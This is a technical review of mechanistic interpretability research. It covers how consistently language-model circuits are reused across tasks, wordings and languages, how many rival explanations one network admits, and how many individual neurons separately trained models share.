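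Instead of finding one circuit for a whole dataset, they found a separate one for each of 1,000 examples per task, keeping the 10% of parts with the highest scores. The task's circuit, S, contains every part that appears in at least half of the examples' circuits. If Cᵢ is the circuit for example i, then

reuse = average over i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|.

Suppose three examples have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. Parts a, b and c each appear in at least two of them, so S = {a, b, c}. S covers three-quarters of the first circuit, three-quarters of the second and half of the third, so reuse is about 67%. A high value means the model relies on mostly the same parts from one example to the next.

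To measure specificity, Li and Subramani removed each task's circuit and tested the model on all six tasks. Let Δ(A, B) be the drop in accuracy on task A after removing task B's circuit. Then

specificity gap for A = Δ(A, A) − average over the other tasks B of Δ(A, B).

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 50, 60, 55, 65 and 60 points. The average of those five is 58, so the gap is only 2 points. The addition circuit is important for addition, but on average barely more important than the circuits for other tasks.

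They repeated the experiment on whole components (heads and MLP blocks) and on individual MLP neurons, using two discovery methods, EAP-IG and a related gradient-based method called RelP.

| Parts | Method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

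Circuits made of whole components are consistent but hardly specific, while the reverse is true of neuron circuits. The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, which makes it less likely that zero ablation simply broke the model.

Some components belong to only one task's circuit, but removing them generally hurt performance on other tasks at least as much as on that one. Addition was the exception. Removing the components that distinguished its circuit from another task's circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

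In Gemma 2 2B, the only model tested with SAE features, the features behaved much like neurons, although researchers designed SAEs to separate the meanings that neurons mix together. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons. The specificity gap, measured here as a share of the model's original accuracy, was 28.3% for features and 29.7% for neurons. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits.

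The IOI results suggest why fine-grained circuits vary so much. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, while removing each example's own top features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani infer that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from one example to the next. A single algorithm for copying names could therefore involve one set of features for "Mary" and another for "John", so low reuse doesn't show that the model uses a new algorithm for each sentence.

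### How much overlap would chance produce?

The component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. To judge that figure, consider two circuits that each contain a random 10% of a model's N components. They share 0.1 × 0.1 × N = 0.01N on average, and together they contain 0.1N + 0.1N − 0.01N = 0.19N. The expected overlap is therefore about

0.01 / 0.19 ≈ 0.05.

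The observed overlap is about ten times as high, but EAP-IG strongly favours MLP blocks. There are few of these, so even circuits with nothing else in common will tend to share them.

The average circuit sizes that Li and Subramani report allow a fairer comparison. In Llama 3.2 3B, a typical task circuit has about 38 of the 672 heads and 20 of the 28 MLP blocks. Two random circuits of this composition would share about two heads and 14 blocks, for an overlap of about 0.17. The actual overlap was roughly 0.35. In Gemma 2 2B, a typical circuit has only two heads but 22 of the 26 MLP blocks. Random circuits would overlap by about 0.63, and the actual overlap was roughly 0.77. So the task circuits overlap more than expected by chance, but only by a factor of about two in Llama and much less in Gemma. The same preference for MLP blocks helps to explain the high reuse in Gemma, because circuits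 that include nearly all the blocks cannot differ much.

The choice of method affects the circuit more than the choice of task. The two methods' circuits for the same task have an overlap of 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), even one method gives different circuits for variants of a single task, with average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 among the top edges. Edge overlap and component overlap are not directly comparable, but these figures show that an overlap of 0.5 can't be judged high or low on its own.

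### A shared algorithm or general machinery?

Li and Subramani favour the view that many of the components that tasks share are general-purpose. Of the 17 components in all six circuits in Llama 3.2 3B, 14 were MLP blocks, which may do things that any task requires, such as converting tokens into a useful representation. The other three were attention heads. One sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern in inactive heads. The other two attended to the relevant parts of the prompt, and one of these focused on digits in addition and names in IOI.

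But a shared MLP block doesn't necessarily do the same thing for every task. Each block in this model has 8,192 neurons, and removing the block disables all of them, so two tasks can both fail even if they rely on different neurons. The circuits for most pairs of tasks had almost no neurons in common, which fits this explanation. The tasks may share a block mainly because it is large enough to hold many separate functions.

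For smaller parts such as neurons, sharing does seem to depend on how closely tasks are related. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the most important 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They grouped the tasks into language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same group and 3.0% between groups. Disabling one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks in its group and by 2.5 points on tasks outside it. Li and Subramani may therefore have found low overlap between neuron circuits partly because most of the tasks they chose have little in common. Their two sets of science questions did share many neurons.

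Tasks in the same group often use similar words, which could explain some of the sharing, although Han and colleagues found that prompt similarity did not fully explain the overlap. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, addressed this by varying the words and the task separately. In five models, EAP-IG found similar circuits for calculations written in numerals and in words, but different circuits when the model had to spell out an expression instead of calculating it. Like Lan and colleagues, they also tested whether one task's circuit could do another task. Arithmetic circuits did not support grammatical tasks, even when the sentences had a structure similar to that of the expressions. These circuits consisted of edges, so two tasks could use the same head and still have different circuits if its output went to different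 places.

The sequence experiments also show that a circuit needs more than general-purpose components to perform a task. The IOI circuit failed to continue numbers or months even though it included every MLP block in GPT-2 small, because it lacked the right attention heads. Removing a circuit hurts performance on a task if the circuit contains anything the task needs, including parts that every task needs. Running the circuit alone on a different task is a better test of whether it contains the parts particular to that task.

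The 78% overlap in GPT-2 Medium should be interpreted narrowly because some of the shared heads are general-purpose ones that also help with capitals and dates. Shared MLP blocks can't explain the figure, since both circuits contain only heads. The intervention doesn't depend on how many heads overlap, so it still supports the claim that inhibition heads can direct the movers away from wrong answers, whether the candidates are names or colours. This step is general in that several tasks can use it, but researchers know what it does and can predict the effect of changing it.

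Without the intervention, GPT-2 Medium relies on content gatherers for the colour task and its inhibition heads interfere, so the experiment does not show that the model normally solves both tasks with the same algorithm. It also does not show that the same link exists in larger models. But it suggests a more precise way to change a model's behaviour than removing components. Disabling a whole head or MLP block to suppress one ability will probably damage others, while redirecting a head's attention on particular prompts leaves it available for other tasks.

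## Does the circuit change when only the wording or the language changes?

A circuit should account for a whole class of inputs, so it should stay the same when the wording changes but the task doesn't. Yet discovery methods often return different circuits when the wording changes. Comparing the circuits' edges can't show whether the model switched to another mechanism or the method picked out different parts of the same one.

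### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a task that is almost pure copying. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and should predict the target. They counted how often each word occurs in Pythia's training data and sorted the words into four frequency bands, matching word lengths across bands. A fifth condition mixed words from all the bands in proportion to their frequency. They corrupted prompts by replacing the repeated five words with random words from the same band, so there was no longer a repeated sequence for the model to continue.

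Researchers ran ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used three fresh sets of prompts for each condition and obtained 75 circuits in total.

Judged by structure alone, the circuits looked specialised. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, for instance, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also bigger than those for common ones.

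To find out whether the differing edges did anything special, the researchers started with the core of edges that all five conditions shared. They added the edges found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy improved in each condition:

transfer efficiency = average gain in the other conditions / gain in the edges' own condition.

Edges specific to rare words would help mainly with rare words, so their efficiency would be low. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in their own condition and by 73.3 points in the others, an efficiency of 97%. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 point. The smallest model had the lowest efficiency, 81%.

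Most of these edges also did not reappear when the researchers repeated the search, and about nine in ten were in only one of the three circuits for their condition. By contrast, the edges present in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation. They think the model has several routes for the same information. ACDC can drop some of these routes but not all, and slight differences between prompts determine which it keeps.

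Edges did keep a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in their own condition. It vanished when the researchers replaced the missing activations with zeros, but zeros also left the three largest models almost unable to do the task. With averages instead, the advantage was not statistically significant, although efficiency fell to 66% in Pythia-1.4B. In a separate, more convincing experiment, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the final position with the one from a prompt in another band. At the most effective layer, the four larger models then predicted the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

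### Testing edges or whole components

These findings depend on how researchers test a circuit. A head can send its output to hundreds of later components, and a circuit may include only a few of those edges. An edge-level test gives clean activations to the selected edges and corrupted ones to the rest. A source-level test is more lenient because it gives clean activations to all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes any of them, so it runs a much larger circuit than the one the algorithm found.

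In Pythia-1.4B, the core that all five conditions shared got about 12% of prompts right in the edge-level test and about 97% in the source-level test, an increase of 85 points. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points. A researcher who ran only the source-level test would think this core was nearly complete and would miss that the edges needed to complete it differ between circuits. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies test whole components, as the source-level test does.

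Failing to find specialisation is weak evidence that it is absent unless the same procedure can find it where it exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token or answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup on MLP blocks.

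The researchers ran their procedure on these six. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and worked on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21 and a transfer efficiency of about −6%, so the extra edges for one rule did not help with the other. This shows that the procedure can tell two very different mechanisms apart, though perhaps not two subtly different ones. It also treats all positions in the prompt alike, so it could miss a difference confined to a few of them.

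The main result held on a second task, subject-verb agreement, with efficiencies of 94% to 99%. The circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger, which suggests that their larger size was specific to the copying task.

### Variants that do seem to change the mechanism

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, by Daking Rai, Mor Geva and Ziyu Yao, reports many cases in which circuits for the same task fail on each other's prompts. The researchers made 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding (tracking which object is in which box). The variants differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter. For example, some had three people instead of two, or a passive sentence instead of an active one.

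They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small and in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Qwen and Llama families. Each circuit kept the top 5% of edges. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than the choice of test prompts could explain.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
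|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |
| Median edge overlap | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Some of the failures were large. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Edge overlap between circuits was at least 0.60 for neighbouring positions but 0.41 for the first and eighth.

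The two studies agree where they overlap. Continuing a repeated sequence is nearly the same task as the one Bayat Makou and colleagues used, and all nine pairs of its variants transferred in both directions. Swapping a common word for a rare one leaves the steps of copying unchanged, but finding the eighth object in a list may well require something that finding the first does not. Rai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that found three interacting mechanisms in entity binding.

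The two studies also judge failure by different standards. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rarer words. Rai and colleagues might have counted that as one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to circuit size, because the larger rare-word circuits contain most of the edges in the others. Size can't explain the 86 one-way pairs so simply, since all the circuits compared within a model had the same number of edges. One variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may only partly overlap. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for one task.

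Edge overlap would have predicted transfer poorly in both studies. It was nearly the same for pairs that transferred in both directions and pairs that transferred in only one. Even the pairs that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45, higher than the 0.37 between largely interchangeable circuits in Pythia-1.4B. Two circuits may differ in hundreds of edges that all have substitutes, but a single missing edge can matter a great deal, as Hanna and colleagues found with EAP. Running each circuit on the other's prompts shows whether the differences matter.

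A successful transfer doesn't prove that there is only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit in Llama. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the circuits found separately for each task. Yet the separate circuits failed on each other's tasks, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. The mixed circuit had combined them, with 15% of its edges coming only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit, and 28% from both.

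To avoid such mixtures, Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for each prompt before looking for circuits. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the method mostly put the two variants into different groups, and in four of those pairs the groups' circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random.

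The order of a prompt may matter more than its wording. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M long strings of Bs and Cs and measured its preference between two possible next words, such as "various" and "successful". The preference changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. They selected up to 12 attention heads that accounted for most of this effect. When they reworded the request for an answer, removing the same heads still reduced the effect by 64% to 93%.

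Rearranging the Bs and Cs had less predictable results. The researchers chose eight heads for one order, then tried to reproduce the effect in another order by swapping in those heads' average outputs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than leaving the model unchanged, the results ranged from 0.89 to −0.84.

Heads chosen using strings of symbols also affected accuracy in ordinary English. One test used 16 short reports, and the task was to determine whether more of them supported one state of affairs than another. Removing eight such heads lowered the model's accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. So the heads are useful beyond the artificial prompts, although removal alone can't show that they do the same thing in both settings.

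### Agreement in 29 languages

Changing the language replaces every word but can leave a grammatical rule in place. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied how Gemma 2B makes verbs agree with their subjects in English and Spanish. Activation patching identified the same attention head in both languages, head 7 in layer 13. Its output at the final position varies mainly along one direction, which separates singular from plural subjects. Neurons in later MLP blocks respond to this direction, including one that promotes plural forms such as "are" when its activation is positive and singular forms such as "is" when it is negative.

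The researchers then took the direction found in English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish ones. The model switched from singular verbs to plural, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. The other top predictions hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than finding the same head in both circuits, because it shows that the head encodes number the same way in both languages. The rest of the circuit was a little less consistent across the two languages, and the MLP block in layer 17 contributed notably more in Spanish.

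Two other Gemma models had an attention head with the same role in a different location. In one, Gemma 2 2B, the English direction completely reversed the Spanish prediction only for plural subjects. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested no other model family and caution that the result may not extend to languages less similar than English and Spanish.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., 2026) covers 29 languages and six models from five families. In 24 of the languages, the present-tense verb changes with the person or number of its subject. It does not change in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish, and in English it changes only in the third person singular, as in "he speaks". The prompts were translations of "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he".

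The researchers put each head's output from a prompt with one pronoun into a prompt with another, and measured what share of the logit difference between the two pronouns' endings this restored. They then correlated the absolute values of these scores between two languages, across all the heads of one model. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same heads matter in the same proportions in both languages.

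The average correlation among the languages that conjugate was 0.59. It was about 0.5 for the contrast between "we" and "they", and between 0.63 and 0.69 for the contrast between "I" and a singular "you". The standard deviation was 0.32, so some pairs of languages had correlations well below the average.

This measure needs two different endings, so it can't be used on a language like Swedish. To include such languages, Gidi and colleagues used a looser measure, the rise in the logit of the correct form alone. By this measure, the conjugating languages had less in common, but they were still much more similar to one another than to the languages that don't conjugate.

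In all six models, English resembled the conjugating languages more closely when the subject required a form like "speaks" than when it required "speak". Both cases are in English, so the increase suggests that models share heads for changing a verb's form, and not just for languages with a similar history or vocabulary.

Gidi and colleagues compared heads that ranked in the top 20 for both of two languages. In each language, these heads divided their attention between the pronoun, the infinitive and the rest of the prompt in very similar proportions, with an average similarity of 0.93. The comparison is coarse because it uses only three categories, and heads with no role in agreement might also score high. Unlike Ferrando and Costa-jussà, the researchers did not test whether a signal from one language works in another. Their prompts resemble grammar exercises more than ordinary sentences,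 and they kept only verbs that the model conjugated correctly.

### Rival explanations of one network

All these comparisons are harder because a network can have many circuits for the same set of prompts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its answers perfectly.

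Next they interpreted each circuit by assigning each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Such gates can form XOR in more than one way. A network might compute "at least one input is on, but not both", or it might compute "first on, second off" and "second on, first off" separately and then combine them. On average, 536 interpretations fitted each circuit, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network.

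Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent the algorithms' intermediate steps. A match counted only if swapping those neurons' activations between inputs changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

Some of these explanations probably differ only trivially, because adding a harmless connection to a circuit makes a new circuit. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so there is little evidence for ruling explanations out. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the improvement levelled off after four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation also left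 more than one candidate.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two mostly separate circuits for IOI in GPT-2. They trained a mask to select a small set of edges that could do the task with all other edges set to zero. They then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one on every test prompt. The circuits shared only 96 edges, compared with about 46 for two random sets of the same sizes.

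Chen and colleagues argue that these are several mechanisms that coexist in the model's normal operation, unlike the backup heads in the original IOI circuit, which take over only when others fail. The experiment doesn't quite establish this. Each circuit ran with about 96% of the model's edges switched off, which never happens in normal use, and the search selected sets of edges that would succeed under that condition. The experiment shows what parts of GPT-2 can do, but the intact model may not use them that way.

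They found further support for this when they removed the first circuit. The rest of the model ranked the right name higher only 46% of the time, no better than guessing, even though it still contained more than 90% of the second circuit. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial to the second circuit in this setting, or that circuit works only when other edges are inactive.

Méloux and colleagues point out that rival explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model, as long as the chosen one does that well. Rival explanations matter more to the question of whether circuits transfer, because even identical copies of a model could yield different circuits.

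### When do two models share an interpretation?

One way around this problem is to compare all the networks that an explanation fits, instead of comparing single circuits. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva use "interpretation" to mean an account of an algorithm, and "implementation" to mean any network that carries out that algorithm. They define two interpretations as equivalent if they have the same implementations.

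Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva approximate the set. If they alter components outside a model's circuit, the result should be a new network that still follows the same algorithm. Their test then works as follows:

1. Make altered versions of both models.
2. Measure how far one model's activations are from those of its own altered version, based on how well a linear map converts each set into the other.
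3. Measure the distance to the second model in the same way.
4. Record whether the model's own altered version is closer, and repeat many times in both directions.

If p is the share of comparisons in which the model's own altered version is closer, the score is

congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|.

If the two models share an algorithm and the test can't distinguish them, each will be closer about half the time, so p is 0.5 and the congruity is 1. The congruity falls to 0.2 if a model's own altered version is closer in 90% of comparisons, and to 0 if it is always closer.

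Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same solution had high congruity with one another. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions but only 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding solutions, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

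They then applied the test to IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using ten altered versions of each model and 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. They interpret this as agreeing with the published circuits, which are consistent within each family but differ between the two. They suggest that a researcher could therefore study the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to understand how Pythia-2.8B does the task.

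Sun and Toneva also prove how much the similarity of activations can show. They define the distance between two interpretations by taking each implementation of one, finding the nearest implementation of the other, and keeping the largest of these gaps in either direction. Under some assumptions about how activations relate to circuits,

distance between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between activations + error terms.

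Each κ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. A detailed interpretation fits only very similar networks, so its κ is small and similar activations guarantee similar interpretations. A vague one, such as "the model finds the right name", fits networks with little in common, which makes its κ too large for the guarantee to be useful. Conversely, a second bound limits how far apart the models' activations can be when their interpretations are close, again allowing for error terms.

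The IOI result is less conclusive than the test on known algorithms. Models in one family share training data and a design, so their activations might be similar even if they used different algorithms. Tigges and colleagues found the same three broad steps in Pythia-160M as in GPT-2 small, with differences in detail. The low score between families could reflect those details or the families' different activations. The test also requires a circuit that has already been found, since it alters only what lies outside it. If a model has several valid circuits, the choice of circuit could affect the score.

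A useful control would be a task that two Pythia models solve in different ways. If their congruity score were low despite their shared training, that would be good evidence that the score reflects the algorithm the models use.

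## Do separately trained models share individual neurons?

Researchers can compare neurons across models without first choosing a task or finding a circuit. They run the same text through two models and check whether any neuron in one is active in the same places as a neuron in the other. Only a small share of neurons have such a counterpart, and the share falls as models grow. Several researchers argued in late 2026 that people can understand most neurons individually. Both claims can be true, because a neuron can have a clear meaning in one model without having an exact counterpart in another.

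### Matching neurons across seeds

The usual measure is the correlation between two neurons' activations, u and v, over T tokens:

corr(u, v) = (1/T) Σₜ (uₜ − μᵤ)(vₜ − μᵥ) / (σᵤσᵥ),

where μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. A value of 1 means that the two activations rise and fall together perfectly.

When each neuron is compared with tens of thousands of others, some will correlate fairly well by chance. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, therefore measured matches against a baseline. They ran five GPT-2 models, trained from different random seeds, on 100 million tokens and found each neuron's best match in each of the other four models. Then they repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of them. Mixing keeps most of the layer's information but destroys the individual neurons,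 so a neuron that matches a mixture equally well has no real counterpart. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5, and acknowledged that this cut-off is arbitrary.

In GPT-2 Medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) counted as shared, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Pythia-160M is close to GPT-2 small in size, so the lower share in GPT-2 Medium may not be due to its larger size. A neuron with a good match in one seed usually had good matches in the others too, typically at a similar depth.

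Most universal neurons were easy to interpret. The most common kind responded to a single word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters had their own universal neuron. Other neurons responded to the previous token, to a position in the text, to grammatical properties such as negation, or to topics such as places in Canada. Many had near-duplicates in the same model.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that some neurons raise the logits of a related set of tokens, such as years, while others lower them. In all five seeds of GPT-2 Medium, neurons that promote tokens became more common after the middle of the network, and neurons that suppress tokens outnumbered them at the very end. Five sizes of Pythia showed largely the same pattern. Networks can therefore have a similar mix of neuron roles at each depth even when few of their individual neurons match.

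Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, studied when these neurons emerge by applying nearly the same test to five seeds of GPT-2 small a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% to 5.71%, and over 80% of those that were universal at one checkpoint still were at a later one. Most had therefore formed by the first checkpoint. The cut-off affected the result more than the stage of training did. At the last checkpoint, a cut-off of 0.4 gave 11.33% and a cut-off of 0.6 gave 2.41%.

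Setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially. The effect was largest in the first layer, one of the two where Gurnee and colleagues found most of the single-word neurons. Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all the other neurons changed very little. If so, GPT-2 small works almost normally with about 94% of its MLP neurons switched off, which is hard to believe. They describe the other neurons as controls, so they may have removed only a sample. This makes the experiment weak evidence that the other neurons don't matter, though it is still good evidence that the universal ones do.

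### Shared neurons across model families

Models that differ only in their random seed are the easiest case. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) instead compared different model families. Their language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, while their vision models had up to 5 billion. In vision, they matched models that generate images with models that analyse them, a demanding comparison because the two kinds are trained for different tasks.

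Different language models split text into different tokens, so the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over the text between token boundaries that both models share. If one model splits a word into "un" and "happy" and another into "unh" and "appy", they average over the whole word. For images, they stretched the activations onto a common grid. They used about 10 million tokens of text and 50,000 generated images.

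Two neurons in different models matched if each was the neuron in its model most highly correlated with the other. Suppose a neuron for Paris in model A correlates best with a neuron for France in model B, but that France neuron correlates better with A's own neuron for France. The two France neurons match, and the Paris neuron has no partner. Dravid and colleagues call the matched neurons Rosetta neurons.

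This test is looser than the one for universal neurons because it sets no minimum correlation. Two seeds of Pythia-160M share 8.6% of their neurons by this test, while Gurnee and colleagues found 1.26% in a model of that size. Neither figure is the true share of common neurons, so trends within one method are more informative.

As models grew, the number of matches followed a power law:

R = c · N^α,

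where R is the number of shared neurons, N is the average number of neurons in the two models, and c and α are constants. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 in both language and vision. If it is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has 10^0.6 ≈ 4 times as many shared ones. The shared fraction is then 4/10, or 40%, of what it was. With an exponent of 0.5 it would fall to 32%, and with 0.7 to 50%.

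Larger models are usually also trained on more data or with a different recipe, which might explain the trend. Dravid and colleagues therefore compared two models trained from different seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. All Pythia sizes are trained on the same amount of text at each step. The table shows the number of matches.

| Model | Neurons | Untrained | After 1,000 steps | Fully trained | Final share |
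|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 51 | 254 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 101 | 630 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 143 | 417 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 97 | 5,192 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 106 | 9,770 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The largest model has 32 times as many neurons as the smallest but only ten times as many matches. The exponent settled at 0.68 to 0.69 after about 25,000 steps, or roughly 50 billion tokens. Before that, the counts fluctuated a lot, and the largest model had almost twice as many matches after 1,000 steps as at the end. Perhaps the two seeds had mostly learned simple properties of text at that point, and later reused some of the matching neurons in different ways.

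The untrained networks, which served as a control, had few matches at any size, even though a larger network offers many more candidates. Untrained versions of the other language and vision models gave a similar result. In a second control, the researchers shuffled one trained model's activations so that the two models' activations no longer corresponded to the same text or images. This left about 20 to 100 matches. The thousands of matches between trained models must therefore come from shared responses to the same inputs.

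Duplicate neurons could still distort the trend. If one model has three neurons for a word and the other has one, only one pair can match, so the shared fraction would fall if larger models had more duplicates. Dravid and colleagues partly addressed this by accepting pairs in which each neuron was among the other's several nearest neighbours. They found more matches, but the exponent stayed in a narrow range below 1. A more serious limitation is that some of the trend lines rest on only three pairs of models, so even a very close fit to a power law is not strong evidence that the same curve continues to much larger models.

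### A capacity model

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a mathematical model based on superposition. A network with more features than neurons can cleanly separate only some features from the rest.

The model ranks features by importance and assumes that the feature of rank r has importance w_r proportional to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Each feature gets an isolation score s_r, which is high if one neuron responds mostly to that feature and zero if the feature appears only in mixtures. The network then solves this problem:

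maximise Σᵣ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σᵣ s_r ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that separating a badly mixed feature is worth more than further purifying a clean one. The limit means that the total amount of isolation available grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N.

At the best solution, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any, so w_r/(1 + s_r) is constant. This gives

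s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cut-off r₀, and zero for the rest. The available isolation determines the cut-off, which grows roughly as N^(1/β). If two networks rank features alike, both will isolate the most important ones, and these neurons will match. The less important features end up in mixtures that differ from one network to the next.

For example, suppose β = 2 and a feature must score at least 3 to match. If r₀ = 100, the feature of rank 50 scores (100/50)² − 1 = 3, so the first 50 features match. Quadrupling the number of neurons roughly doubles r₀, so about the first 100 features then match. The feature of rank 10 also becomes cleaner, with its score rising from 99 to about 399.

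The number of matches thus grows as N^(1/β), and an exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.67. But β can take any value above 1, so the model could fit any exponent below 1. The model also predicts that shared neurons become more selective as networks grow while the others stay mixed, which is a better test of it.

The researchers tested this in language models by comparing each neuron's output weights with every token in the vocabulary. They used excess kurtosis, a statistic that is zero for a bell curve, to measure how strongly each neuron's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. Average excess kurtosis rose with model size for shared neurons but stayed near zero for the others. For the vision model OpenCLIP, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether the images had a single visual feature in common. The proportion of neurons that passed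 this test rose with model size among shared neurons and fell among the others.

Shared neurons in larger Pythia models also responded more often to specialised text, especially code and mathematics. The researchers used one such neuron, from Pythia-6.9B, to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages. On a scale where 1 means finding all the JavaScript and nothing else, it scored 0.98. An unshared neuron that had also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection.

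### The case for studying neurons

Gurnee and colleagues took the small number of universal neurons as evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most behaviour. Many researchers had already turned to SAEs for a similar reason. Opinion began to shift in 2026, when Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons can give circuits as sparse as SAE features do.

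In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that presents a working hypothesis. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that proposed the universality hypothesis. He now thinks that he and his colleagues misread some of their best-known evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts.

In one example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars. The news site Newsroom America (2026) reports that Cammarata now believes the neuron detects a V shape common to both. In another example, a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata says no later neuron reads that combination.

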